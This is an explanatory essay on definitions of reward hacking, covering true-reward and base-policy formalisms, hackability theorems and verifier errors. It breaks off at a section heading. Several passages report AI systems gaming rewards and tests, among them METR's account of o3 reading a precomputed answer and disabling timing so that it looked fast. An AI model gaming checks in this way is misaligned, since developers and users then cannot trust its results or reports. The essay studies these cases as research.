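# Do definitions of reward hacking that rely on a "true reward" assume the line they claim to draw?

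## What is reward hacking, and why do its definitions mention a true reward?

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, occurs when an AI system scores well on the measure its developers use to train or test it but fails at what that measure stands in for. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, and people now also apply it to language models that write code and carry out tasks on a computer. Stand-in measures are common in machine learning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) mentions user ratings as a stand-in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) for working code.

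A high score reached in a way nobody foresaw can be a failure or a discovery. A definition of reward hacking has to distinguish the two, and the formal definitions use a second measure, the "true reward", to do so. People disagree about whether using a true reward makes this distinction or assumes it.

### Rewards, policies and proxies

A household robot can illustrate the basic terms. The example comes from *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the people who built them. A reward function gives a number to each state and action, such as a positive number when the robot brings a mug nearer the sink and a negative number when it breaks the mug. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the expected total reward the policy collects. The return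 is usually written J(π, R), for policy π and reward function R, and "expected" means averaged over many runs, because chance affects each run.

Suppose the designer wants a tidy house but needs something a camera can count, so the designer gives the robot one point for each item that disappears from view. This is a proxy reward, the reward function actually used in training or scoring, written R̃. Ten things lie on the floor, and in the time available the robot can either put eight of them where they belong or push all ten under the sofa. Pushing has a return of 10 on R̃ and tidying has a return of 8, so training favours pushing. Now suppose a second function, R, gives one point for each item in its proper place. The same two policies then get 0 for pushing and 8 for tidying. In the formal definitions, R is the true reward, the function that a definition takes to express what people really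 want, and pushing things under the sofa is a textbook reward hack.

Designers often have little choice but to use proxies. What they want may happen too rarely for a learner to find it by chance, or it may be too hard to write down, like the suitably polite tone of conversation that Dharna and colleagues mention.

### A flipped brick, a circling boat and a strange move

Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one. They therefore added smaller rewards for steps along the way, a technique called reward shaping. Their published scheme gives 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1 for stacking it. While designing these rewards,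 they calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. According to Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, the arm was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face, and it earned that reward by flipping the brick over so that the bottom face was on top.

The retelling leaves out that the flip earned a partial reward, meant for grasping, and that the researchers also had a reward for the finished stack. A flipped brick earns nothing under that second reward. In this case, something very like a true reward was already written down.

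The boat comes from a video game called CoastRunners. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei report in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that they trained an agent on the game's own score, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The game's makers, not OpenAI, had designed the scoring rule, and Clark and Amodei describe finishing the race only as the goal most humans understand the game to have. Dharna and colleagues add that with a slightly different layout of targets,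 or no lagoon, the same reward would probably not have produced the circling.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, played Move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, explains in an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues that Go players learn from childhood to play this kind of move, a shoulder hit, only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot recalls that in DeepMind's London office, the colleague narrating the game stopped talking for a moment, and the room spent the next hour or two unsure what the plan was. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and professionals now treat the idea as part of Go.

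The arm, the boat and AlphaGo all surprised their developers, and all scored well on the reward they were given, so neither surprise nor a high score can distinguish a hack from a discovery.

Krakovna and colleagues, then at DeepMind, attribute the difference between welcome and unwelcome surprises to the specification, meaning the reward together with the rest of the training set-up. Ingenuity leads to Move 37 when the specification is right and to the flipped block when it is wrong. But they concede that both kinds of surprise sit on a single spectrum, with no "objective way to distinguish between them," a problem the later literature has not resolved. Their diagram orders the spectrum by how correct the specification is. On their account, a specification is correct when it captures what the designer had in mind, so this ordering already depends on the designer's wishes.

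They also observe that the same behaviour can look good or bad depending on the job. The flip is a success for someone testing whether a learning algorithm can maximise whatever reward it gets, but a problem for someone who wants stacked bricks.

Six years later, Dharna and colleagues, with Krakovna among the co-authors, reach much the same conclusion. They write that powerful optimisation is agnostic to human intent and does not distinguish a brilliant insight from a clever loophole. One of their examples is hard to classify as either. Martin Riedmiller and others trained a controller for the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place inside a fusion reactor. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the plasma physicists had thought impossible, but it did so partly by using coils that were there for another purpose and that put heavy mechanical strain on the machine.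 The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy but asked the team not to use it again.

### From "intended" to a true reward

Informal definitions cover all this by referring to intent. Krakovna and colleagues describe specification gaming as satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving the "intended outcome". Dharna and colleagues define reward hacking as an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Rogero writes of a high-scoring strategy that is not the intended behaviour. NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating on an evaluation through the gap between what the evaluator meant a task to measure and how the task works in practice. NIST considers the evaluator's intent to be what matters, not the model's.

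Definitions can still rely on the word "intended" even where researchers have made detection very concrete. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only when the agent's commands themselves show the purpose, for example when it edits a program that collects the measurements, so the auditors never need the agent's stated reasoning. They keep ambiguous specification gaming in a separate category and leave eleven borderline cases out of the count. But the benchmark's overall definition is still pursuit of the score without "the intended engineering work".

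In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) class an action as gaming when it scores highly and a model's developers or users did not intend it. They measure this with a specific rule for each of eight test settings. In one setting, a model gets a programming problem with a set of unit tests, one of which expects a wrong answer. Code that passes every test, including the wrong one, counts as gaming. A computer can apply this rule, which works because the researchers know which test is wrong. A programmer who took that test for a real customer requirement might write the same code and think it served the customer well.

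Some researchers wanted to define reward hacking mathematically, and the word "intended" can't be used in an equation. Cassidy Laidlaw opens a talk called *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* with the boat example. Laidlaw says that people more or less know reward hacking when they see it, but that it is hard to define formally, and that the lack of a definition has held back attempts to prevent it.

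Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance "according to the true reward function". This definition refers to a true reward function, R, instead of the designer. Because R is the same kind of object as the proxy, R̃, anyone who has both can compute and compare the returns J(π, R̃) and J(π, R) for any policy π. Skalse and colleagues could then ask whether raising the proxy return can ever lower the true return, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) could set a threshold relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving.

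Later work also defines reward hacking against a true reward. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), which is about detecting hacks that a model's written reasoning conceals, this reward is "often unavailable", and for reasoning tasks it also depends on whether the steps are complete and sound. A reward can be well defined even if nobody can observe it, but someone still had to decide that sound steps belong in R. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking by the "intended task" in one paragraph and by the true reward in the next, and treats the change of wording only as a gain in precision.

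### Two uses of the term

"Reward hacking" refers to two phenomena that often occur together but don't have to. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives them separate names. Misspecified-reward exploitation happens when training reinforces a strategy that the developers would have preferred not to reward, as with the Lego arm and the boat. Task gaming happens when a model cheats on a task set in its prompt, regardless of how it was trained.

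METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is mostly about task gaming. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast piece of code for a graphics chip. o3's code searched the running program for the answer the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and switched off the synchronisation needed for accurate timing, so that it seemed to finish almost instantly. METR notes that the model receives no reward for its scores on these tests, and takes the cheating as evidence of habits that were rewarded in training. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* raises the possibility that training on sound rewards instead instils a persistence that later leads to cheating. Conversely, a model can learn flattery from a reward that favours it, with no task to cheat on.

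The two also differ in what the system could have known. METR notes that the boat agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, whereas o3 answered no all ten times it was asked whether its plan for the graphics-chip task followed the user's intention.

Both kinds of reward hacking involve a measure and something the measure stands in for. In misspecified-reward exploitation, the measure is the training reward, which stands in for what the developer wants. In task gaming, it may be a set of test cases, which stand in for what the user wants. Cases of task gaming, the newer kind, are no easier to sort. METR finds that it often takes specialist knowledge to tell a clever optimisation from a brittle hack. It also describes agents that searched for an answer key that did not exist. METR counted those runs as reward hacking, but admits it is unclear whether such a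 search is cheating at all.

### The relocation charge

When a definition uses a true reward R, whether a behaviour counts as a hack depends on what R rewards. If R rewards a red brick resting on a blue brick, the flip is a hack. But a researcher who only wanted to see whether the algorithm could maximise an arbitrary number might set R to the height of the bottom face. R would then be the same function as R̃, so the two returns would be equal for every policy and nothing the arm did could count as a hack. Move 37 could also become a hack if a Go teacher wanted a program that plays as professionals traditionally played and wrote an R that rewards conventional moves. Under that R, the shoulder hit on the fifth line exploits a proxy that only counts wins.

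The relocation charge is the claim that true-reward definitions move the line between creativity and exploitation into the true reward instead of drawing it. Someone has to decide whether flipping a block counts as stacking it and build that decision into the true reward, R, before comparing returns, so the comparison only reproduces that decision.

The charge is against the idea that the mathematics can be used to identify which behaviours are hacks, not against the mathematics itself. Answering it directly would require an intent-free criterion, meaning a test for reward hacking that a person can state and apply without mentioning what any designer, user or agent intended. A test that relies on terms such as "loophole", "undesired", "the spirit of the task" or "correct specification" does not qualify, because these terms all depend on what somebody wanted.

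A criterion should also agree with the usual verdicts on familiar cases, which are that the arm and the boat were hacking and Move 37 was creative. Those verdicts may well depend on knowing what people wanted, but we can still use them to test a criterion that doesn't. Similarly, a new blood test has to agree with diagnoses that doctors reached some other way, but a laboratory can then run it without asking a doctor. "The agent changed the file that computes its score" is an intent-free criterion, since someone unfamiliar with the project could check it from a log. But it gives the wrong verdict on the arm and the boat, because neither changed any file.

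## What does it mean for a proxy to be hackable relative to a true reward?

The definition that Skalse and colleagues gave applies to a pair of reward functions, R₁ and R₂. It also needs a set of policies, Π, and an environment: the states, the actions, the starting point and the chances of moving from one state to another. R₁ and R₂ are hackable relative to Π if Π contains two policies, π and π′, such that

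J(π, R₁) < J(π′, R₁) and J(π, R₂) > J(π′, R₂).

In words, switching from π to π′ raises the return on one function and lowers it on the other. If Π contains no such pair of policies, the reward functions are unhackable. They can still be unhackable if π′ has a higher return than π under R₁ but the same return under R₂.

The robot that pushes things under the sofa meets the definition, because switching from tidying to pushing raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Those two policies are enough to make the proxy hackable relative to the true reward, even if no training run would produce them.

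A pair of reward functions can be unhackable in two uninteresting ways. The functions may be equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies in Π in the same order. Or one of them may be trivial, meaning it gives every policy in Π the same return and so cannot reverse any ranking. Skalse and colleagues wanted to know whether other unhackable pairs exist, such as a true reward and a cruder proxy that is still safe to optimise. One such proxy, which they call a simplification, keeps every tie in the true reward, never reverses a ranking, and turns at least one strict ranking into a tie.

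### Three rooms and eight policies

Their worked example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a reward, and the robot's return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. If the robot always cleans the same set of rooms, it has eight possible policies, from cleaning nothing to cleaning everything. The proxy [1, 1, 1] gives one point per room, in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen. It can be compared with two candidates for the true reward that differ only in the kitchen's value.

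| Rooms cleaned | Proxy [1, 1, 1] | True reward [1, 1.5, 2] | True reward [1, 1.5, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic, bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic, kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

With a true reward of [1, 1.5, 2] for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, any two rooms are worth more than any one room, since the two lowest values add up to 2.5 and the highest single value is 2. A proxy that counts rooms therefore never puts two policies in the wrong order, so the pair is unhackable and the proxy is a simplification of the true reward. With [1, 1.5, 3], the kitchen alone is worth 3, more than the 2.5 for the attic and bedroom together. The proxy ranks those policies in the opposite order, giving the kitchen 1 and the other two rooms 2, so the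 pair is hackable.

The two cases have the same house, proxy and eight policies, and differ only in the value the true reward gives the kitchen. As that value rises from 2, the answer to whether the proxy is hackable changes once it passes 2.5. Whether a clean kitchen is worth 2.4 clean attics or 2.6 is a question about the household, and someone has to answer it before applying the definition.

Hackability is also a property of the two reward functions, not of the robot's behaviour. A robot that maximises this proxy cleans all three rooms, which is the best policy under both true rewards. The policies that the proxy misorders matter only if something prevents this, such as a flat battery or training that stops early. Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is far from guaranteeing hacking. Cleaning the attic and bedroom is worse than cleaning the kitchen but better than cleaning nothing,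 so whether it counts as a hack depends on what it is compared with. *Correlated Proxies* compares policies with its base policy.

Leaving rooms out of the proxy can also be safe or unsafe. If every room is really worth 1, a proxy of [1, 1, 0] is unhackable, but [1, 0, 0] is hackable because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for which omissions are safe. Their only general method for this robot is to compare every two sets of rooms under both reward functions, which requires already having the true reward.

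### Why almost every pair is hackable

The pair with [1, 1.5, 2] is unhackable only if the robot never varies what it does. Suppose one robot always cleans just the bedroom, while another cleans just the kitchen four days out of five and rests on the fifth. Their expected proxy returns are 1 and 0.8, and their expected true returns are 1.5 and 1.6. If Π includes policies like these, the pair is hackable, because switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

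Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. If a set of policies Π contains an open set, then any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on Π are equivalent on Π. A set of policies is open if any small enough change to the action probabilities of a policy in the set gives another policy in the set. The set of all policies contains an open set, so when every policy is available, the only unhackable proxies are those that order all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that value all policies equally.

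The proof depends on the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted. Skalse and colleagues call these numbers visit counts. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward there multiplied by the visit count there:

J(π, R) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is the visit count under π. The return is therefore linear in the visit counts. In the cleaning example, the chances of cleaning each room play the part of the visit counts, and the return is a weighted sum of those three chances.

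Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. For the cleaning robot, that point lies in a cube. Because returns are linear in these counts, all the points with the same R₁ return lie on a flat sheet, and the sheets for different returns are parallel. R₂ has its own set of flat, parallel sheets. Any policy inside the open set has one R₁ sheet and one R₂ sheet passing through it. If the two sheets cross at an angle, they divide the space around the policy into four wedges, and in one of these the R₁ return is higher and the R₂ return is lower than at the policy itself. Because the set is open, some point in that wedge, close to the original policy, belongs to another policy in Π, so the pair is hackable.

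If a pair is unhackable, its sheets must therefore coincide at this policy. Since all the sheets are flat and parallel, they then coincide everywhere, so R₁ and R₂ rank exactly the same policies as equal. The two rewards must also increase in the same direction, or every strict ranking would be reversed. They are therefore equivalent. For a robot that can clean each room with any probability, the only non-trivial room rewards that are unhackable with respect to [1, 1, 1] are its positive multiples, such as [2, 2, 2].

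The theorem still applies if we ignore policies that no competent learner would end up with. Skalse and colleagues tried keeping only policies within some small margin of the best return, and keeping only nearly deterministic policies. Both sets still contain open sets, which is enough for the theorem to hold.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem without relying on linearity. The paper is mainly about agents that plan inside a learned simulation of their environment, and it applies Skalse and colleagues' definition to pairs of simulations instead of pairs of rewards. Returns are not linear in the simulation's probabilities, so the proof uses small changes to a policy. If some small change raises one return without raising the other, then some small change raises one and lowers the other.

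Finite sets of policies are the exception. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward and almost any finite policy set Π, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative. Along the way, the strict ranking of some pair of policies must reverse, and it becomes a tie before it does. The reward function at the first such tie is the proxy.

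"Almost any" reflects a correction from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which points out that the original theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. With only two policies, for instance, a second reward function can only rank them the same way, the opposite way or equally, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial, respectively. The correction does not change the main conclusions. The exception is not much practical help, because the proof constructs the safe proxy from the true reward.

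So whether a proxy counts as hackable can also depend on the choice of Π. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical but particularly strict, and proves that a proxy is unhackable on a set of just two policies, the proxy's optimal policy and a reference policy. On the set of all policies, the same proxy and true reward would be hackable unless they were equivalent or one was trivial.

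The theorem makes it hard to use hackability to separate exploits from discoveries, because nearly every pair of different reward functions is hackable. AlphaGo's reward for winning and the Go teacher's reward for conventional moves are one such pair.

The definition also doesn't restrict what the true reward can be. Skalse and colleagues prove that any policy is optimal under some reward function, such as one that gives 0 for every action the policy might take in a given state and −1 for every other action. The definition therefore allows a true reward, however perverse, under which a boat circling in a lagoon is behaving optimally.

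Skalse and colleagues also conclude that a reward for a narrow task will invariably be hackable relative to a true reward meant to capture human values broadly. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to give a machine a reward for one limited job without worrying about everything else they value. For example, whether a reward for washing dishes is hackable depends on whether anything besides clean dishes counts.

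### Which function is the true one?

The definition doesn't specify which of R₁ and R₂ is the true reward. If the two functions are swapped, the same two policies still satisfy it when taken in the other order. Suppose one function is the score in the game CoastRunners and the other is a reward for finishing the race. A boat that circles scores higher than a boat that finishes but does worse on the finishing reward, so the pair is hackable. OpenAI's team wanted the boat to finish, so they would count circling as the failure. A player who wanted a high score but trained an agent to finish would have the same hackable pair and would count finishing as the failure.

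Skalse and colleagues call this symmetry "counter-intuitive", since their work is motivated by the difference between a proxy and a true reward. They considered two ways of removing it. The first is to look only at sequences of policies in which the proxy return keeps rising, as it should during training, and ask whether the true return ever falls. This doesn't remove the symmetry, because if two functions rank two policies in opposite orders, a sequence that goes from the policy with the lower proxy return to the other raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The second is to consider only policies that are close to optimal for the proxy, but the main theorem covers those too.

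They also offer simplification as an asymmetric alternative. A simplification may tie policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it may not rank one policy above another when the true reward ties them. The proxy [1, 1, 0] for three equally valuable rooms is unhackable but is not a simplification, because it ranks the attic above the kitchen, which the true reward ties. Simplification is stricter than unhackability, so it makes safe proxies even rarer.

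Skalse and colleagues admit that symmetry makes the definition "arguably too strict". It counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return as well as the reverse, but a system optimising the proxy is unlikely to find such policies if they are complicated. For example, they say, an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Simple policies with a low proxy return and a high true return are more worrying, because an agent might find one early in training, which would lead people to trust the proxy, and then do worse on the true reward as training went on.

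They suggest two looser versions for future work. One would ignore reversals unless the true returns differ by more than some threshold. The other would weigh reversals by how likely training is to encounter the policies involved. The threshold version would break the symmetry, because measuring the difference requires knowing which returns are the true ones. But whoever applies the definition would have to supply that information, just as they supply the two functions in the original.

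### Sorting accepted answers into correct and hacked

Recent work applies the definition to language models trained with verifiable rewards. A program called a verifier checks each answer, for example by comparing it with an answer key or running tests on code, and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. The verifier mistake that matters most for reward hacking is accepting a wrong answer, because training then makes that answer more likely.

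Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, model this by adding a second label to every answer. R is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer, and c is 1 if the answer is correct. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, which leaves two kinds of accepted answer: correct ones, and incorrect ones, which they call hacks. The proxy return is p, the probability that the verifier accepts an answer. If q is the share of accepted answers that are hacks, the true return is p(1 − q), the probability of a correct answer. In an idealised model of training, p never falls. But the true return falls whenever

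p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p),

which means that the growing share of hacks costs more correct answers than the rising acceptance rate adds. The model before and after such a stretch of training provides the two policies that Skalse and colleagues' definition requires.

They tested this on a small language model. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, for example, then 112212 becomes 121221211221. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt also included a hint that had the right last two digits but an error earlier on, so the model could pass by copying it. Over 20 rounds of training, the share of answers to test prompts that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent.

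The case is less clear than it looks because the second pair of figures depends on c. Moya and colleagues note that their verifier accepts every correct answer "for this definition of correctness", which requires all twelve digits to be right. Someone who needed only the last two digits would set c equal to R, and the same training run would then count as an improvement from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, with no hacks.

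Moya and colleagues prove that the training record cannot determine which description is right. Two runs could have the same starting model, verifier and random choices, with every accepted answer correct in one and some accepted answers hacks in the other. Training never uses c, so both runs have the same prompts, answers, rewards and updates at every step. A monitor that reads only this record must therefore reach the same conclusion about both. Even a monitor designed on the assumption that some accepted answers are hacks cannot identify them, since swapping the labels "correct" and "hack" on the accepted answers would leave the record unchanged. In a smaller experiment with a simple neural network, the researchers scored a single set of training runs in three ways. Average correctness rose when every accepted answer counted as correct and also when the two labels were swapped, but it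 eventually fell under the original labels.

The proofs apply only to monitors that have nothing but the training record. Moya and colleagues accept that knowing more about a task can rule out some ways of assigning correctness. They also show that a little outside information helps a lot. When they revealed the correctness labels for about a quarter of accepted answers and used them to adjust training, the digit model reached 95.2 percent correctness. But those labels came from the same c that the researchers had fixed at the start. The proofs establish that the split between correct and hacked answers must come from outside the verifier's record, but leave open whether it must come from what somebody wanted.

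Researchers separate correct answers from hacks in several ways. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use arithmetic. They trained a small model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a verifier that accepts both the right product and a planted wrong answer. Because this determined which rewarded answers were hacks, they could measure what drives hacking. Hacks made up 12.8 percent of rewarded answers before training. After training, the average was 2.5 percent when the verifier accepted each planted answer on only one problem and 16 percent when it accepted the same planted answer on all of them, though results in the second case varied widely between runs. The product of two numbers does not depend on what anyone wants, but the planted answers count as wrong only because the model's job was to multiply, and arithmetic does not establish that.

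*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines a false positive as an incorrect answer that the verifier accepts, and uses a stricter verifier as an "operational proxy" for correctness. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues' definition, this compares one proxy with another and treats the stricter one as the true reward.

Stricter checkers are not always right, though. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) is a survey covering 58 studies of verifier errors. In one study, some programs passed a coding benchmark's original tests but failed an extended set, which would normally mark them as false positives. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong. Answer keys contain errors too. In HumanEval, another coding benchmark, 11 percent of the reference solutions are wrong.

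Gupta and Joshi define verifier errors against the reward that "the designer intends", usually a correct final answer, and note that "This is already a choice". A right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive for a laboratory that trains for sound reasoning, but not for one that trains for right answers.

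## Does comparison with a base policy draw the line?

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan wrote *Correlated Proxies* because they found Skalse and colleagues' condition for a safe proxy too restrictive. Almost no proxy meets it, and they wanted a definition of reward hacking that fits realistic cases.

One gap is the lack of a standard for what counts as a reasonable proxy. Suppose someone trains a system on R̃ = −R, where R is the true reward. Raising the proxy return lowers the true return, but few people would call this reward hacking, because −R was never a sensible stand-in for R. The other gap is how bad a result has to be to count as reward hacking. If training on a learned reward makes a chatbot write gibberish, something has clearly gone wrong, but mediocre answers are a less clear case. Training on an imperfect proxy rarely produces the best possible policy, so falling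 short of the best can't be enough.

### A base policy and two definitions

*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) fills both gaps with a base policy, written π_base, which represents ordinary behaviour in the task. It describes this policy as the behaviour a designer may have had in mind when writing the proxy, or the behaviour that supplied the data for a learned proxy.

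In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars share a motorway and its on-ramp with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of the average commute time, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Speed is a sensible proxy as long as people drive as they usually do, since cars go faster when traffic is flowing.

The definition of a reasonable proxy generalises this. A proxy is r-correlated with the true reward if the two have a positive correlation, r, over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

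E_base[ (R̃(s, a) − J(π_base, R̃)) / σ_R̃ × (R(s, a) − J(π_base, R)) / σ_R ] = r > 0.

E_base is an average over the states and actions the base policy visits. Returns in this definition are discounted averages per step, not totals, so each bracket measures how far the reward for a state and action is above or below the base policy's average. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of that reward over the same visits, puts the two rewards on a common scale. The proxy −R has a correlation of −1, so it fails. A learned reward passes if it is accurate enough on the base policy's visits. If its mean squared error there is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, r is at least 1 − ε.

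Reward hacking then occurs when a policy π, optimised for an r-correlated proxy, does worse on the true reward than the base policy:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

The reasoning is that the designer would have been better off keeping the base policy. Unlike the definition of a hackable pair, this one uses the two reward functions differently, since training maximises R̃ while R sets the threshold.

With human play as the base policy and the usual true rewards, the circling boat is a hack because it does worse than people at finishing the race, and AlphaGo's play is not a hack because it does better than professionals at winning. But under the Go teacher's R, AlphaGo's play still counts as a hack, provided that conventional play and winning are correlated in human games.

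The threshold can also give odd results, because it depends on how good the outcome is and not on how the system reached it. Suppose the base policy for the household robot is a tired parent who puts away three of the ten things on the floor. A robot that puts away four things and pushes six under the sofa has a true return of 4. This beats the parent's 3, so the robot is not reward hacking, even though most of its proxy return came from pushing things under the sofa. A badly trained robot that puts away two things and hides nothing is reward hacking, because its true return is only 2.

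### Five environments

The researchers applied the definition to five simulated tasks to check that it fits recognised cases of reward hacking. In the traffic task, the policy trained to maximise average speed stops a self-driving car on the on-ramp and leaves it there. Cars on the motorway drive faster because they no longer have to let anyone in, but the commutes of drivers stuck behind the stopped car grow without limit.

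In the pandemic task, a policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy omits the political damage they cause. In the glucose task, a policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient, and the proxy gives more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. In the gridworld, a simple game, a robot waters tomatoes but gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

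The remaining task uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot on scores from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to rate answers. The proxy reward comes from a reward model with 70 million parameters, and the true reward comes from one with 8 billion.

The table gives the median true return over five training runs (higher is better). The penalty discourages large departures from the base policy.

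| Task | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | — |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five tasks, the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and training on the proxy alone gives a lower true return than the base policy. The definition therefore counts all five as reward hacking, which matches the ordinary judgment. This is good evidence that it covers known hacks, but the researchers chose tasks already familiar as examples of reward hacking and tuned the training so that hacking would occur. None of the tasks includes a surprising strategy that people welcomed, so the experiments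 don't test whether the definition can distinguish such a strategy from a hack.

Most of the policies trained on the proxy alone fall so far below the base policy that the exact threshold hardly matters. It matters more for some of the policies trained with weaker penalties. In the pandemic task, two of these had median true returns of −12.29 and −12.20, while the base policy had −12.26. The definition classes only the first as reward hacking, although their returns are nearly the same.

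The threshold depends on the base policy, which the researchers built differently for each task. For traffic, they trained a policy to imitate a standard model of human driving; for glucose, a conventional insulin controller; and for the pandemic, a mixture of real government strategies and hand-written ones. For RLHF, they used the chatbot before reinforcement learning. In the gridworld, they trained a policy on the true reward itself, then made it act at random 10 percent of the time to leave room for improvement.

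Anyone can record how people drive without asking what a designer wants, so a base policy can be free of intent in a way the true reward may not be. But choosing human driving as the standard is a judgement about what a reasonable result looks like, and the gridworld's base policy comes directly from R. The choice also can't be arbitrary. If the Lego arm's base policy moved at random and never stacked a brick, a true reward for stacking would be 0 in every state it visited. The reward's standard deviation would be 0 and the correlation would be undefined, so the definition would not apply to the flip.

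### A guarantee on familiar ground

The definition leads to a method for preventing reward hacking. On the blocked on-ramp, the proxy fails because the cars are in a situation that human drivers almost never create. This suggests training on the proxy while keeping the policy close to situations that the base policy visits. Theorem 5.1 of *Correlated Proxies* turns the idea into a guarantee. For an r-correlated proxy,

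(J(π, R) − J(π_base, R)) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [ (J(π, R̃) − J(π_base, R̃)) / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ],

on condition that π visits only states and actions that the base policy also visits.

The left side is the improvement in true return, which the designer wants but can't measure. The right side is the improvement in proxy return minus a penalty. The penalty depends on χ² (chi-squared), which quantifies how much the new policy's occupancy measure differs from the base policy's. χ² is calculated by dividing the new policy's visit frequency for each state and action by the base policy's, averaging this ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtracting 1. It is 0 when the two policies have the same visit frequencies.

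Suppose r is 0.8 and a new policy's proxy return is one standard deviation above the base policy's. If χ² is 1, the penalty is √(0.36 × 1) = 0.6, and the true return must have risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If the new policy has the same proxy return but differs more from the base policy, so that χ² is 4, the penalty is 1.2 and the lower bound is −0.25, so the true return may have fallen.

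The researchers therefore train policies to maximise J(π, R̃) − λ√χ², where the theorem suggests setting λ to σ_R̃ × √(1 − r²). They can't calculate χ² exactly in large tasks, so they train a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart and estimate the ratio of visit frequencies from its output.

Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty, but it usually applies to the policy's choice of actions and uses KL divergence, another measure of how two probability distributions differ. Penalising actions can fail to prevent gradual drift. In the glucose task, a policy can stay close to the base policy's actions by giving slightly less insulin at each step, while the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. The best result with the usual penalty was −73.4 thousand, slightly worse than the base policy, while the penalty on visits gave −47.6 thousand. The researchers also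 prove that almost none of the penalties on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in general. In RLHF, where a whole answer counts as one action, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising visits, but χ² still did slightly better than KL, with 16.94 against 16.81.

So the definition has practical value, regardless of what it settles about creativity, but the method still depends on the true reward. The results in the table come from the best penalty strength for each task, which the researchers identified by looking at true returns. A poor choice can bring the hacking back. In the traffic task, a penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave −54.35 thousand instead of −1.15 thousand.

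### An action the base policy never takes

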